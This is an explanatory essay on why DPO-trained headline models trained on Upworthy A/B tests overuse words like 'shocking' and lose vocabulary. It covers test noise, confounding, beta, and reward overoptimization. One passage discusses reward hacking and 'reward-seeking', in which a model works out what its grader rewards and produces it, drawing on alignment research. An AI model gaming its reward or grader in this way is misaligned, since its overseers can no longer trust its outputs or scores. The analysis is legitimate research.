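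Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose that adding "shocking" to a headline raises clicks by 20% on a quarter of articles and lowers them by 4% on the rest. The average effect is a gain of 2% (a quarter of 20, minus three quarters of 4), even though the word lowers clicks on three articles out of four. A headline model receives the article, so it could in principle learn where the word helps, but it would need enough tests of the word on both kinds of article.

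Some evidence suggests that effects do vary like this. Publishers have long used "curiosity gap" headlines, which describe an article vaguely to make people click. *When curiosity gaps backfire* notes that earlier experiments disagreed on whether these beat informative headlines, and proposes a theory of curiosity to reconcile the results. In Banerjee and Urminsky's draft, the effect of one feature sometimes depended on another. For example, stories about individual people drew extra clicks on average, but fewer extra clicks when the headline was also emotionally charged. A model that learned each effect separately and then used every successful device at once would miss these interactions.

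### When a win may be luck

A more basic problem with the death penalty test is that its winner may not be better at all. On the slide, Sudhir attributes the winner's 38% higher click-through rate (39% without rounding) to "framing, not content". But the winner got only seven more clicks than the loser, with 26 from 2,974 impressions (0.874%) compared with 19 from 3,017 (0.630%).

The standard check compares the gap between the rates with the gap that chance alone typically produces. Pooling the two versions gives 45 clicks from 5,991 impressions, a rate *p* of 0.751%. Then

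$$z = \frac{0.00874 - 0.00630}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{3017}+\frac{1}{2974}\right)}} = \frac{0.00244}{0.00223} \approx 1.1$$

So the gap is only about 1.1 times a typical chance fluctuation, while researchers usually require at least 1.96. Two equally good headlines would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.27, where *p* now stands for this probability). The data are compatible with anything from the "loser" leading by about 0.2 percentage points to the "winner" leading by about 0.7.

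If the true rates were 0.630% and 0.874%, an editor would need about 19,600 impressions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than six times as many as this test had.

Upworthy's average test was slightly larger than this one but had the same problem. With 3,569 impressions per version and a click-through rate of 1.5%, one headline has to beat another by nearly 40% for the difference to be significant. The wording effects described above are mostly between 1% and 6%. A single test would need roughly 420,000 impressions per version to detect a 5% improvement reliably. Researchers can measure such small effects, and a model can learn them, only by pooling thousands of tests.

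Marking a winner in the death penalty pair hides how weak the evidence is, and basic DPO doesn't adjust for that uncertainty. If all possible differences were equally plausible beforehand, the marked winner would have a 14% chance of being the weaker headline. But most headlines for the same article probably perform fairly similarly. If true differences are typically around 20%, the chance of a wrong label rises to about 27%.

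For common features, many of these errors cancel out. Headlines with a number in them will sometimes win or lose by luck, but over thousands of pairs the number's small real advantage remains. Jung and An's results support this. In one version of their experiment, they replaced the counts with bare wins and losses, including narrow ones that could easily be chance, and the model's accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points.

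Results for rare words depend more on luck. If 1,000 words had no effect on clicks, and each appeared in one headline but not the other in ten pairs, about 55 of them would be on the winning side at least eight times by chance. In a model's training data, those words would appear to attract clicks. Jung and An's overall accuracy would hardly show this, because each rare word affects so few pairs. But a model that writes headlines can use such a word any number of times.

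Engineers can reduce the noise by discarding pairs without a significant difference, as Jung and An did for some of their models, but some differences pass this filter by luck. A test with four headlines contains six possible pairs, so the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is well above 5%. Stopping a test when one version is ahead, as Upworthy's editors could, also produces more false winners. The remaining pairs tend to exaggerate how much better the winner is, because only large gaps pass the filter in a test of ordinary size.

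### When the randomisation fails

All of this assumes that Upworthy showed visitors the headlines at random. It probably didn't between June 2013 and January 2014, the period covered by Matias and colleagues' 2024 correction. Upworthy's software chose headlines at random throughout, but the site had so many visitors that it used a web cache, which stores a finished page and sends the same copy to many people. Matias and colleagues think the cache was sending out one version at a time.

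If a caching fault occurred, everyone who visited during one period saw headline A, and everyone who visited during the next saw headline B. The comparison then depends on who was online at each time. Some versions received many more impressions than others in the same test, which suggested a problem because random assignment should give them nearly equal numbers. The timing of these imbalances was consistent with a caching fault. Matias and colleagues couldn't get the cache's settings from the company that ran it, so this explanation is well supported but unconfirmed.

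The data now has a column marking the affected tests, so they are easy to leave out, as Jung and An did. Banerjee and Urminsky's draft and *Negativity drives online news consumption* came out before the correction, so their estimates may include tests that weren't properly randomised. The fault needn't have favoured any particular kind of wording, so it may have added more noise than bias. Still, someone training a model has little reason to keep the faulty tests when 78% of the tests remain without them.

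### Learning from records that nobody randomised

Training on ordinary click logs risks confounding, where something else influences both the wording and the result. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* gives the example of Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title, which may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on such records might call a luxury riverside house affordable.

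Loghmani used answers from an online forum about academic life to show how a model picks up such a pattern. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people were visiting. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model, first by imitation and then by DPO on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers.

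After imitation, 13.7% of the model's answers contained "Happy", close to the expected one in seven. After DPO, 21.2% did. Monday answers had only a slight advantage in the training pairs. When only one of the two answers came from a Monday, it won 958 times and lost 887 times, a success rate of 52%. Adding the same greeting to randomly chosen answers would show how much of the rise comes from that advantage.

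Loghmani then used the Upworthy archive to measure what a firm loses by not running experiments. He kept one randomly chosen version from each test, as if Upworthy had published only one headline per article. He trained a model to predict click-through rates from these records and tested it on real pairs from other A/B tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.74. A model trained on the experimental comparisons scored 0.82.

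Ordinary records thus contain much useful information. The gap of 0.08 probably overstates the value of randomisation, because the first model was also trained on only about a quarter as many headlines.

The model without experiments had partly learned which months were busy. Engineers normally limit such overfitting with a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, and they choose its strength by checking predictions on held-back records. But those records contain the same monthly pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern looks better on them than it should. For Loghmani's largest model, a penalty of 18,000 worked best on the held-back records but 50,000 worked best on the real A/B tests, a difference that a firm without any experiments would have no way to discover.

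His proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates the confounder's effect on the result and subtracts it before training. He made the estimate using an instrumental variable, a variable that changes the confounder and affects the result only through it. For rentals, this would mean estimating how price affects bookings, removing that effect, and training the model on what was left.

He tested the method on sports headlines with an invented measure of success, so that he would know the right answer. Cheerful headlines scored higher, and headlines that mentioned popular teams got a bonus. Teams from the East Coast of the US were the most popular. A good method should produce cheerful headlines without inserting more East Coast teams. In a second, harder version, he made popularity fall as cheerfulness rose. The bonus fell by 1.05 points for every point that cheerfulness added, so cheerful headlines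 no longer scored any better in the records.

The table shows the average cheerfulness of 3,000 generated headlines, with the number that mentioned East Coast teams in brackets.

| Training | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 (613) | 0.48 (613) |
| Recorded success, uncorrected | 0.73 (1,190) | 0.49 (1,119) |
| Recorded success, with popularity given to the model as text | 0.80 (544) | 0.49 (845) |
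| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 (531) | 0.85 (490) |
| True cheerfulness score, with some noise | 0.88 (466) | 0.88 (466) |

Without a correction, the model wrote about East Coast teams nearly twice as often as it did after imitation alone, and in the harder version it became barely more cheerful. Telling the model how popular each team was solved most of the problem in the easier version, but not in the harder one. DeconfoundLM came close to the ideal in both versions.

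These results are good, but the problem was built to suit the method. Loghmani knew what the confounder was, could measure it, and had made its effect a simple addition. A real publisher would have to identify the confounders first, and some can't be separated cleanly from the writing. As Loghmani notes, Upworthy's click-through rates may have changed from month to month partly because its editors changed, in which case subtracting the monthly pattern would also remove some of the effect of better headlines. Even a perfect correction would only give a publisher what a good A/B test already provides, a fair score for the headline as a whole.

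## Why does one sensational word spread so far?

A word that helps a headline only slightly can end up in almost half of a model's headlines, because DPO training with a low beta multiplies small advantages. The mathematics of DPO shows how large this effect can be.

### The model that DPO aims at

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a formula for the ideal trained model, the one that earns the most reward after paying the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

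$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible headline *y* for article *x* by exp(reward/beta). The number *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Now suppose that the word "shocking" adds a fixed amount δ to the reward of any headline. Every headline with the word then gets an extra factor of exp(δ/β), and the others don't. If headlines with and without the word are otherwise equally good, the odds of using it (the share of headlines with the word divided by the share without) change in a simple way:

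$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right)$$

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore rises by δ/β.

In the Yale study, *From What Works to Why It Works*, the share of headlines with "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The odds grew about 110-fold, from 7:993 to 437:563, which raised the log-odds by 4.70. With beta at 0.1, this takes a reward advantage δ of only 0.47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a headline with that advantage beats an otherwise equal one 61.5% of the time.

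Counting headlines gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 headlines from the reference model, 7 contain the word and 993 don't. Multiplying the 7 by 110 gives 770, which is 43.7% of the new total of 1,763 (770 plus 993).

A word that wins 61.5% of its comparisons has odds of winning of 1.6 to 1. Training multiplies the word's odds of appearing by 1.6 raised to the power 1/beta. With beta at 1, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.6, taking the word from 0.7% to 1.1%. With beta at 0.1, they grow by a factor of 1.6 to the tenth power, or about 110.

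The Yale model's beta is unknown, so the table shows three possible values. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how preference training can ruin a model's output, treats 0.1 as the usual setting. The last column gives the rise in click-through rate that would produce each win rate in an average Upworthy test, with about 3,600 impressions per version.

| Beta | Reward advantage needed | Share of equal pairs the word must win | Rise in clicks needed |
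|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 55.8% | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 61.5% | about 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 91.3% | about 28% |

At a beta of 0.5, the word would need an effect far larger than any researchers have measured in the Upworthy archive. At 0.1 or below, an ordinary effect is enough or nearly enough. An average negative word raises clicks by 2.3%, so a headline with one would win about 55% of otherwise equal tests. That would raise "shocking" from 0.7% to about 4.5% at a beta of 0.1, and to about 24% at 0.05.

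### How training gets there

In a hypothetical set of 200 preference pairs, exactly one headline in each pair contains "shocking", and that headline wins 123 times and loses 77 times. Each win pushes the word's probability up and each loss pushes it down. At the start of training, all pushes are equally strong, so the probability rises overall.

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. As the word becomes more likely, pairs where it wins therefore count for less and pairs where it loses count for more. These effects balance when the model's implied probability that the word wins equals its actual win rate, 61.5%. That implied probability depends on beta times the change in the word's log-odds. With beta at 0.1, the log-odds must rise by 4.7 to reach the balance, which is a roughly 110-fold increase in the odds and makes the word very common.

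Cleaning the data by discarding pairs without a significant difference removes many wrong labels, but it also makes a word's record look more one-sided. In an average Upworthy test, a word that raises clicks by 2.3% wins about 55% of otherwise equal pairs. Among the pairs with a significant difference, it wins about 64%. At a beta of 0.1, the filter would raise the word's final share from about 4.5% to about 65%, although its effect on readers is the same. An engineer who cleans the data this way would also need to raise beta.

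### Checking the formula against other experiments

Loghmani's "Happy Monday!" experiment provides a rough check of the formula. Monday answers had beaten answers from other days by 958 to 887, or about 52% to 48%. With beta at 0.1, the formula predicts that the share of answers containing "Happy" would rise from 13.7% after imitation training to 25.5% after DPO. The actual share was 21.2%, which the formula would give with a beta of about 0.15. So a small advantage can visibly change how often a model uses a phrase.

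Meta's chat assistant fits less well. When the weight on hearts was 0.1, the share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. If hearts gave "bye" the same bonus everywhere and training had reached its optimum, tripling the weight to 0.3 should have tripled the rise in log-odds and put "bye" in about 14% of replies, but the share was only 2.8%. A farewell rarely makes sense mid-conversation, so using "bye" there may have lowered a reply's helpfulness score. Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum.

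The calculation for "shocking" rests on several assumptions of this kind:

- Training reaches the optimum. This is doubtful, because engineers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data. If training stopped early, the word's true advantage in the data must have been larger than the table says.
- The word adds the same reward on every article. This is also doubtful, since readers may like "shocking" on a story about an execution and dislike it on one about a library.
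- Headlines with the word are otherwise as good as those without. In practice, "shocking" probably comes with other features that win clicks, such as withholding the key fact. The word could then spread partly on the strength of those features.
- The reference model used the word equally often on all articles. It probably favoured grim stories. The advantage would then have to be larger, because the word can't go above 100% on the grim stories and must also spread to articles where it was very rare.
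- The 0.7% describes the reference model. If the researchers first trained a model to imitate winning headlines, the reference model may already have used "shocking" more often, and DPO would have had less left to do.
- The Bradley-Terry formula describes the wins. For a small advantage this matters little, because other common formulas give similar results.

These errors don't all shift the estimate in the same direction, so 61.5% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The safer conclusion is that, with beta around 0.1, a word can rise from 0.7% to 43.7% without readers finding it irresistible.

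### Why general-purpose words gain most

The winning Batman headline presented the story as one person's opinion about "this superhero", which made the reader wonder which superhero she meant. A model can't reuse that exact idea for a story about the death penalty or a new bus timetable, but it can use the word "shocking" in headlines for all three.

Training updates the model after each batch of perhaps a few dozen pairs. What made one Batman headline better than another may matter in only one batch, and the next batch pushes the model's weights in an unrelated direction. But a word that suits any article appears in batch after batch. In the example with 200 pairs, its wins outnumber its losses by 46, while luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 14. An idea that occurs in only one pair has one win or one loss, which is almost no evidence of whether it helps.

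Training also cancels out whatever the two headlines share. If both mention Batman, one headline makes the model more likely to use the name and the other makes it less likely. The model therefore learns from the differences in wording, and the differences that recur across thousands of articles are mostly stylistic. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about reward hacking in general. They use the term "survivor features" for surface traits, such as length or a deferential tone, that remain visible after training has reduced a complicated human judgement to one score. A model can produce these traits more easily than it can improve the substance.

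Selection also plays a part, because a count of overused words will always turn up general-purpose ones. A word that fits only one story can't appear in 43.7% of headlines, however strongly training favours it. But selection alone doesn't explain why the figure is so high.

Recent research on reinforcement learning examines a more general version of this problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. The main example is reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with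 a simplified mathematical model. In that model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough, and rarer strategies need more diversity.

"Shocking" resembles such a strategy, since it was rare at first and works on any article. If the comparison holds, training on data from a site like Upworthy, which covered everything from superheroes to executions, should produce more of this inflation than training on data from a cricket magazine with the same number of A/B tests. With the cricket magazine, a model could also learn which players or match results readers like, and use them repeatedly. On a general site, little except style carries over from one story to the next.

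But the comparison is limited because the framework concerns reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out during training, while DPO learns from headlines that already exist. In the formula for the ideal model, the log-odds also rise by δ/β whether the articles cover one topic or a hundred, so variety could matter only through what the model learns before training stops or how accurately it estimates each feature's reward. This prediction has not yet been tested, but one could train two models on the same number of pairs, one set from a single topic and the other from many, and count the general-purpose words in their headlines.

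### One shift for every headline

Preference training may also change the model internally in a way that makes a single word more likely everywhere. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and uses it to compute the probability of each possible next token. Li and colleagues found that preference training adds nearly the same shift to the hidden state at every position, for every prompt, and for both winning and losing texts. Such a shift can raise the probability of one token across all outputs.

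The training does little to correct this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two texts. In four models whose output had collapsed, the shared shift lowered the log-probability of both texts by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. (A fall of 15 divides a probability by more than 3 million.) The models could still rank new texts very well. One picked the best of four answers 99.5% of the time, but nearly all the answers it wrote itself degenerated into repeating the fragment "textt".

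To show that the shift caused the repetition, the researchers added the shift to a model without this training. That model also began to repeat the fragment, but random shifts of the same size didn't have this effect. When the researchers subtracted half of the shift's effect on token probabilities from the collapsed model, the repetition stopped.

It would be a mistake to read the rise of "shocking" as a mild case of the same illness. Most of the collapses came from a method that averages the score over the tokens in a text and keeps pushing the two texts apart for much longer than DPO does. Standard DPO with a beta of 0.1 did not collapse, even after three times the usual amount of training. The repeated tokens were also mostly rare fragments of no use to anyone, while "shocking" is a real word in readable headlines. (Two of the models did get stuck on forms of the ordinary words "collision"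 and "crash", after training on descriptions of driving.)

Headlines may still be riskier than the long answers in those experiments. Li and colleagues estimate that DPO stops widening the winner's lead once it reaches about 5/β in total log-probability. That is about 0.3 per token for an answer of 182 tokens, the average in their data, but would be 2.5 per token for a headline of 20 tokens. The headline figure is close to the 2.4 for SimPO, a related method that damaged the models' writing in many of their runs. Nobody seems to have measured the shared shift in a model trained on headlines.

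### Headlines that nobody tested

After training, the model writes headlines that differ from those in the tests. For example, it may call a library's Sunday hours shocking, although Upworthy never tested a headline like that against a plainer one. The model's implied reward for such a headline is an extrapolation from other stories.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO treats its estimate of the reward as exact. DPO therefore favours a text that looks slightly better than another even when the estimate for it is much less certain, although the safer text is often the sensible choice. As a result, mathematical guarantees for DPO require data that cover everything the model might write. A few headlines per article, all by human editors, cover far less than that.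 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends comparisons that cover the kinds of responses the model will produce after training.

Errors in the estimated reward don't cancel out, because training makes headlines more likely when their estimated reward is high, whether the estimate is right or wrong. If the model picked headlines at random, the overrated ones would balance the underrated ones. With beta at 0.1, overrating a headline by 0.3 multiplies its probability by about 20, and underrating it by the same amount divides its probability by about 20. Error alone can therefore make one headline about 400 times as likely as another that is equally good.

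If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s* and have nothing to do with true quality, then

$$\text{average overestimate in the trained model's headlines} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}$$

For *s* = 0.3 and a beta of 0.1, the overestimate is 0.9. The model's headlines would then appear to beat the reference model's about 71% of the time, even if they were no better. With a beta of 0.5, the overestimate falls to 0.18 and the apparent win rate to about 54%.

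The preference pairs also can't show how readers would respond if "shocking" appeared in every second headline. Upworthy's readers presumably saw the word only now and then, and each pair compares headlines for one article with the rest of the site held fixed. The word might quickly lose its appeal when repeated, but the model can't learn that from these pairs.

### When more training makes the writing worse

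Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such errors grow with training. Asking people to judge every version of a model would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of texts that the gold model had labelled. Then they optimised texts for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

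At first both scores rose. Later the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. The researchers described the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. The curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

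In both formulas, *a* stands for the initial benefit and *b* for the damage that builds up, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. For example, with the made-up values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the true quality under best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to results for up to 1,000 texts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

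In this experiment, the gold model always marked the text it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no random error. The quality still fell, which means that better headline A/B tests with more readers wouldn't remove the problem. Gao and colleagues also show that one simple kind of error can't explain the decline. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true score would on average rise by a fixed fraction of any gain in the learned score, so optimising would never make the text worse. Something else must happen far from the training data, and poor extrapolation is an obvious candidate.

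Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, but they improved steadily with more. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original kept it from drifting as far, but didn't improve its true quality at any given distance. Stopping the training early would have had the same effect, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

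DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, reports that Rafailov and other researchers found this in 2024. Sometimes the decline began before the model had seen all the data once.

Newer results suggest that the usual checks can miss the problem. Li and colleagues compared 17 training runs that started from the same model, Llama-2, and used general chat data. For each run they measured how accurately the trained model ranked pairs of answers it hadn't seen, and how often an outside reward model preferred its answers to the starting model's. Runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to produce worse answers, with a correlation of −0.78, and a second reward model gave almost the same figure. Choosing among these 17 models by ranking accuracy would therefore have tended to select one that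 wrote poorly. The runs used different training methods, so this doesn't show that improving a given model's ranking always harms its writing. Standard DPO did well, with answers that beat the starting model's on about two thirds of prompts.

A publisher would make an equivalent mistake by judging a headline model on how often it picks the winners of past A/B tests.

### Perhaps the word simply works

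A less troubling explanation for the rise of "shocking" is that readers click more on headlines that contain it. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because the formula turns a 61.5% win rate into a 43.7% share whether the wins come from readers' tastes, other features of the same headlines, or luck. With a beta of 0.1, this explanation requires the word to raise clicks by about 6%. That is more than the 2.3% for an average negative word, but "shocking" is stronger than average.

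Even a real effect wouldn't justify using the word on nearly half of all stories, but a publisher should still want to know whether the model has learned something true about its readers or a quirk of the data.

The easiest check is to take the pairs in the Upworthy archive in which only one headline contains "shocking" and count how often that headline won. About 150 independent pairs would be enough to distinguish a true win rate of 61.5% from 50%, while distinguishing 55.8% from 50% would take nearly 600. If the word won only about half the time, that would cast doubt on both its popularity with readers and the simple calculation above, and its spread would need another explanation, such as the other words it tends to appear with.

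Retraining would show where the model learned to use "shocking" so often. Researchers could remove every pair in which either headline contains the word, train a new model with the same settings, and count how often it uses "shocking". If the rate stayed near 0.7%, the original model must have learned the habit from those pairs. If the word still became common, the model must have generalized from similar words, such as "horrifying" or "unbelievable", or from a broader preference for dramatic wording. A comparison model should be trained with the same number of random pairs removed, to control for the smaller dataset. Researchers could also keep the pairs with "shocking" but choose their winners by coin toss. The word would then appear just as often in the training data, but those pairs would give no sign that it attracts clicks.

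Finding out whether the word causes clicks would take a new experiment with readers, because the pairs could still mislead in the same way after any of this retraining. A publisher could choose articles at random, write a headline for each, and make a second version that differs only in the word "shocking". Detecting a 6% effect would take roughly 300,000 impressions per version, about as many as in 80 ordinary Upworthy tests, and these could be spread over 80 articles. Choosing the articles at random is essential because it would include the library stories on which no editor would have tried the word.

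If "shocking" raised clicks by 6% across such articles, the model's prediction of what readers click on would be correct, at least while the word remained uncommon. If the word helped only on grim stories, the model would have overgeneralised. A third group of articles, on a page where half of the other headlines also contained "shocking", would test whether the word still raises clicks once the model has made it common.

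## Why does the vocabulary shrink?

The spread of "shocking" explains little of the vocabulary loss that Sudhir reported for the Yale headline model. If a headline has about 15 words, a word that appears in 43.7% of headlines makes up about 3% of the model's words. For rare words to vanish, the model must also have drawn the other 97% from a narrower vocabulary.

### One article or the whole site

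A headline model can repeat itself within one article or across many. Asked for ten headlines about the library's Sunday hours, it may write almost the same one ten times. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fiction, where a chat model began three stories with "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. A headline model may also write ten quite different headlines for the library and ten for the bus timetable, but build all twenty from the same few phrases.

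Readers usually see one headline per article, so they notice repetition across articles. When the draft headlines for a single article are alike, the editor has nothing to choose between. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected gain from having a judge pick the better of two drafts equals the average difference in quality between the drafts, multiplied by the judge's skill at spotting the better one. If the drafts are equally good because they are all alike, choosing between them gains nothing, even with an A/B test on a million readers.

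### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. If option *i* has share *p_i*, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{effective number} = e^{H}$$

The effective number is easier to interpret. A model that uses five openings equally often has an effective number of 5. If it uses one opening 96% of the time and the other four 1% each, the effective number is 1.25, although all five still occur.

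Entropy also links variety within an article to variety across a site. The effective number across the site equals the typical number within one article, multiplied by a factor that grows with how much the choice depends on the article. Suppose a site covers five kinds of story equally often, and the model has one fixed opening for each kind, different from the other four. The effective number of openings is 1 within an article but 5 across the site, so readers would see plenty of variety. If every kind of story gets the same mix of openings, the factor is 1 and the site is no more varied than a single article.

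Other measures count words directly. Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences divided by the total number. The headlines "The shocking truth about Sundays" and "The shocking truth about buses" contain eight two-word sequences, of which five are different, so distinct-2 is 0.625. Distinct-*n* falls as a sample grows because common phrases recur, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

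Text can score high on distinct-4, a measure of variety, without being well written. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) trained small models from scratch, some with a bonus for spreading out their probabilities. The strongest bonus raised distinct-4 from 0.28 to 0.80, but it also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, from 48 to 787. Mahapatra argues that perplexity and quality are separate matters, but a model that picked words at random would also get a high distinct-4.

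The share of the top words and the survival of rare words describe the two ends of the vocabulary. Survival depends heavily on sample size. A word that a model uses once in 1,000 headlines has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. If training halves that rate, the chance falls to 39%. A word can therefore disappear from a sample even if the model has only become somewhat less likely to use it.

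These measures can give different results. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in a model's next-token probabilities from variety in its finished texts and reports that imitation and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Narrowing with perfect data

Suppose a model has five ways to open an article's headline, and the rewards in the table are exactly right. With beta at 0.1, the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies each opening's share by exp(reward/0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

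| Opening | Share before | Reward | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 7.39 | 73% |
| B | 30% | 0.1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| C | 15% | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| E | 5% | −0.1 | 0.37 | 0.5% |

The effective number of openings falls from 4.0 to 2.2. Readers barely distinguish these openings, since A would beat E in only 57% of comparisons. Yet A goes from 8 times as common as E to about 160 times as common, and C and D lose most of their share. More data wouldn't prevent this, because the data contain no errors.

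Training doesn't always reduce variety, though. In this example, the highest-reward openings were already the most common. If the rewards are reversed, so that E earns 0.2 and A earns −0.1, moderate training makes the rarer openings more common, and variety increases at first.

| Beta | Effective number, best openings common at first | Effective number, best openings rare at first |
|---|---|---|
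| Before training | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With a low enough beta, the best opening crowds out the rest wherever it started.

For a large number of openings that start out equally common, there is a simple rule. If their rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then

$$\frac{\text{effective number after}}{\text{effective number before}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

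With beta at 0.1, a spread of 0.1 leaves 61% of the variety and a spread of 0.2 leaves 14%. Even at 0.2, the better of two typical openings would win only about 57% of the time. If the differences are pure noise, the model narrows just as much as it would if trained on real preferences, but towards openings that won by luck.

### Imitating only the winners

Training by example doesn't have to reduce variety, because a model that imitates perfectly uses each phrase as often as its examples do. The imitation model in Loghmani's forum experiment nearly did this with "Happy". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can end up either less varied or more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning on examples can correct either error.

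But the winners may be a narrow set. Keeping one package from each Upworthy test discards 78% of the packages. A word that appears in five packages from different tests then has about a 30% chance of disappearing from the examples, even if it has no effect on clicks. The model can still produce the word because of its original training, so this alone shouldn't eliminate the word from its output.

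Imitation can also carry phrases from one article to another. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) tracked the probability a model assigned to various answers during training. As the model learned the answer to one question, it also became more likely to give that answer to unrelated questions in the training set. A headline model might similarly start describing a bus timetable with phrases that won clicks for a story about Batman.

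Zhang and colleagues measured variety at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, using versions with 70 billion weights. They had each version continue each poem 30 times and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The untuned model scored 45.4%, the model after imitation 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved the score, so imitation removed more points. Some of the lost variety may not have been useful, because an untuned model often strays from the task.

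The DPO model could still vary its writing. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for five continuations instead of one, with a probability for each, its score rose to about 30%.

### The squeezing effect

DPO also lowers the probability of the losing text, which can take probability from unrelated words. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step against one word lowers that word's score and raises every other word's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest boost.

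The table shows one deliberately large step against D, a word from a losing text.

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% |

D could fall by at most one percentage point. B fell by six points and C by more than three, although neither appeared in the losing text, and A gained all the points the others lost.

In DPO, the simultaneous push towards the winner cancels this side effect where the two headlines first differ, because the preceding words are the same in both. After that point the preceding words differ, so the push cancels the side effect only partly.

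Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on six small models, using 5,000 training pairs from each of two public collections of preferences between chat answers. During DPO, the winning answers, the losing answers and paraphrases of both all became less probable, while the words that were already most likely became more so. The log-probability of an answer made from these most likely words rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which is more training than engineers normally do.

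They also tried to weaken squeezing by training the model to imitate the losing answers as well as the winning ones before DPO. This should help if squeezing is worst when the losing text is already improbable, and it did. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives" rather than to preference training itself. Easy negatives are losing texts that the model already ranks well below the winner. Upworthy's losing headlines are rarely easy negatives, since Jung and An's untrained model could hardly tell them from the winners. Squeezing may therefore be milder with headline tests than with chat data, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

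### A taste for familiar text

People who rate chat answers tend to prefer familiar wording, so training on their ratings pushes a model further towards what it already writes. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same question and had equal correctness scores. The researchers used an untuned language model to calculate how probable each answer was, and the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

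They describe this with a weight α on the logarithm of the text's original probability. The ideal trained model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *r*_true is the reward without the taste for familiarity, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. If α equals β and all five openings from the earlier example are equally good, training squares their shares. After rescaling, the shares are 56%, 32%, 8%, 3.5% and 1%, and the effective number of openings falls from 4.0 to 2.9.

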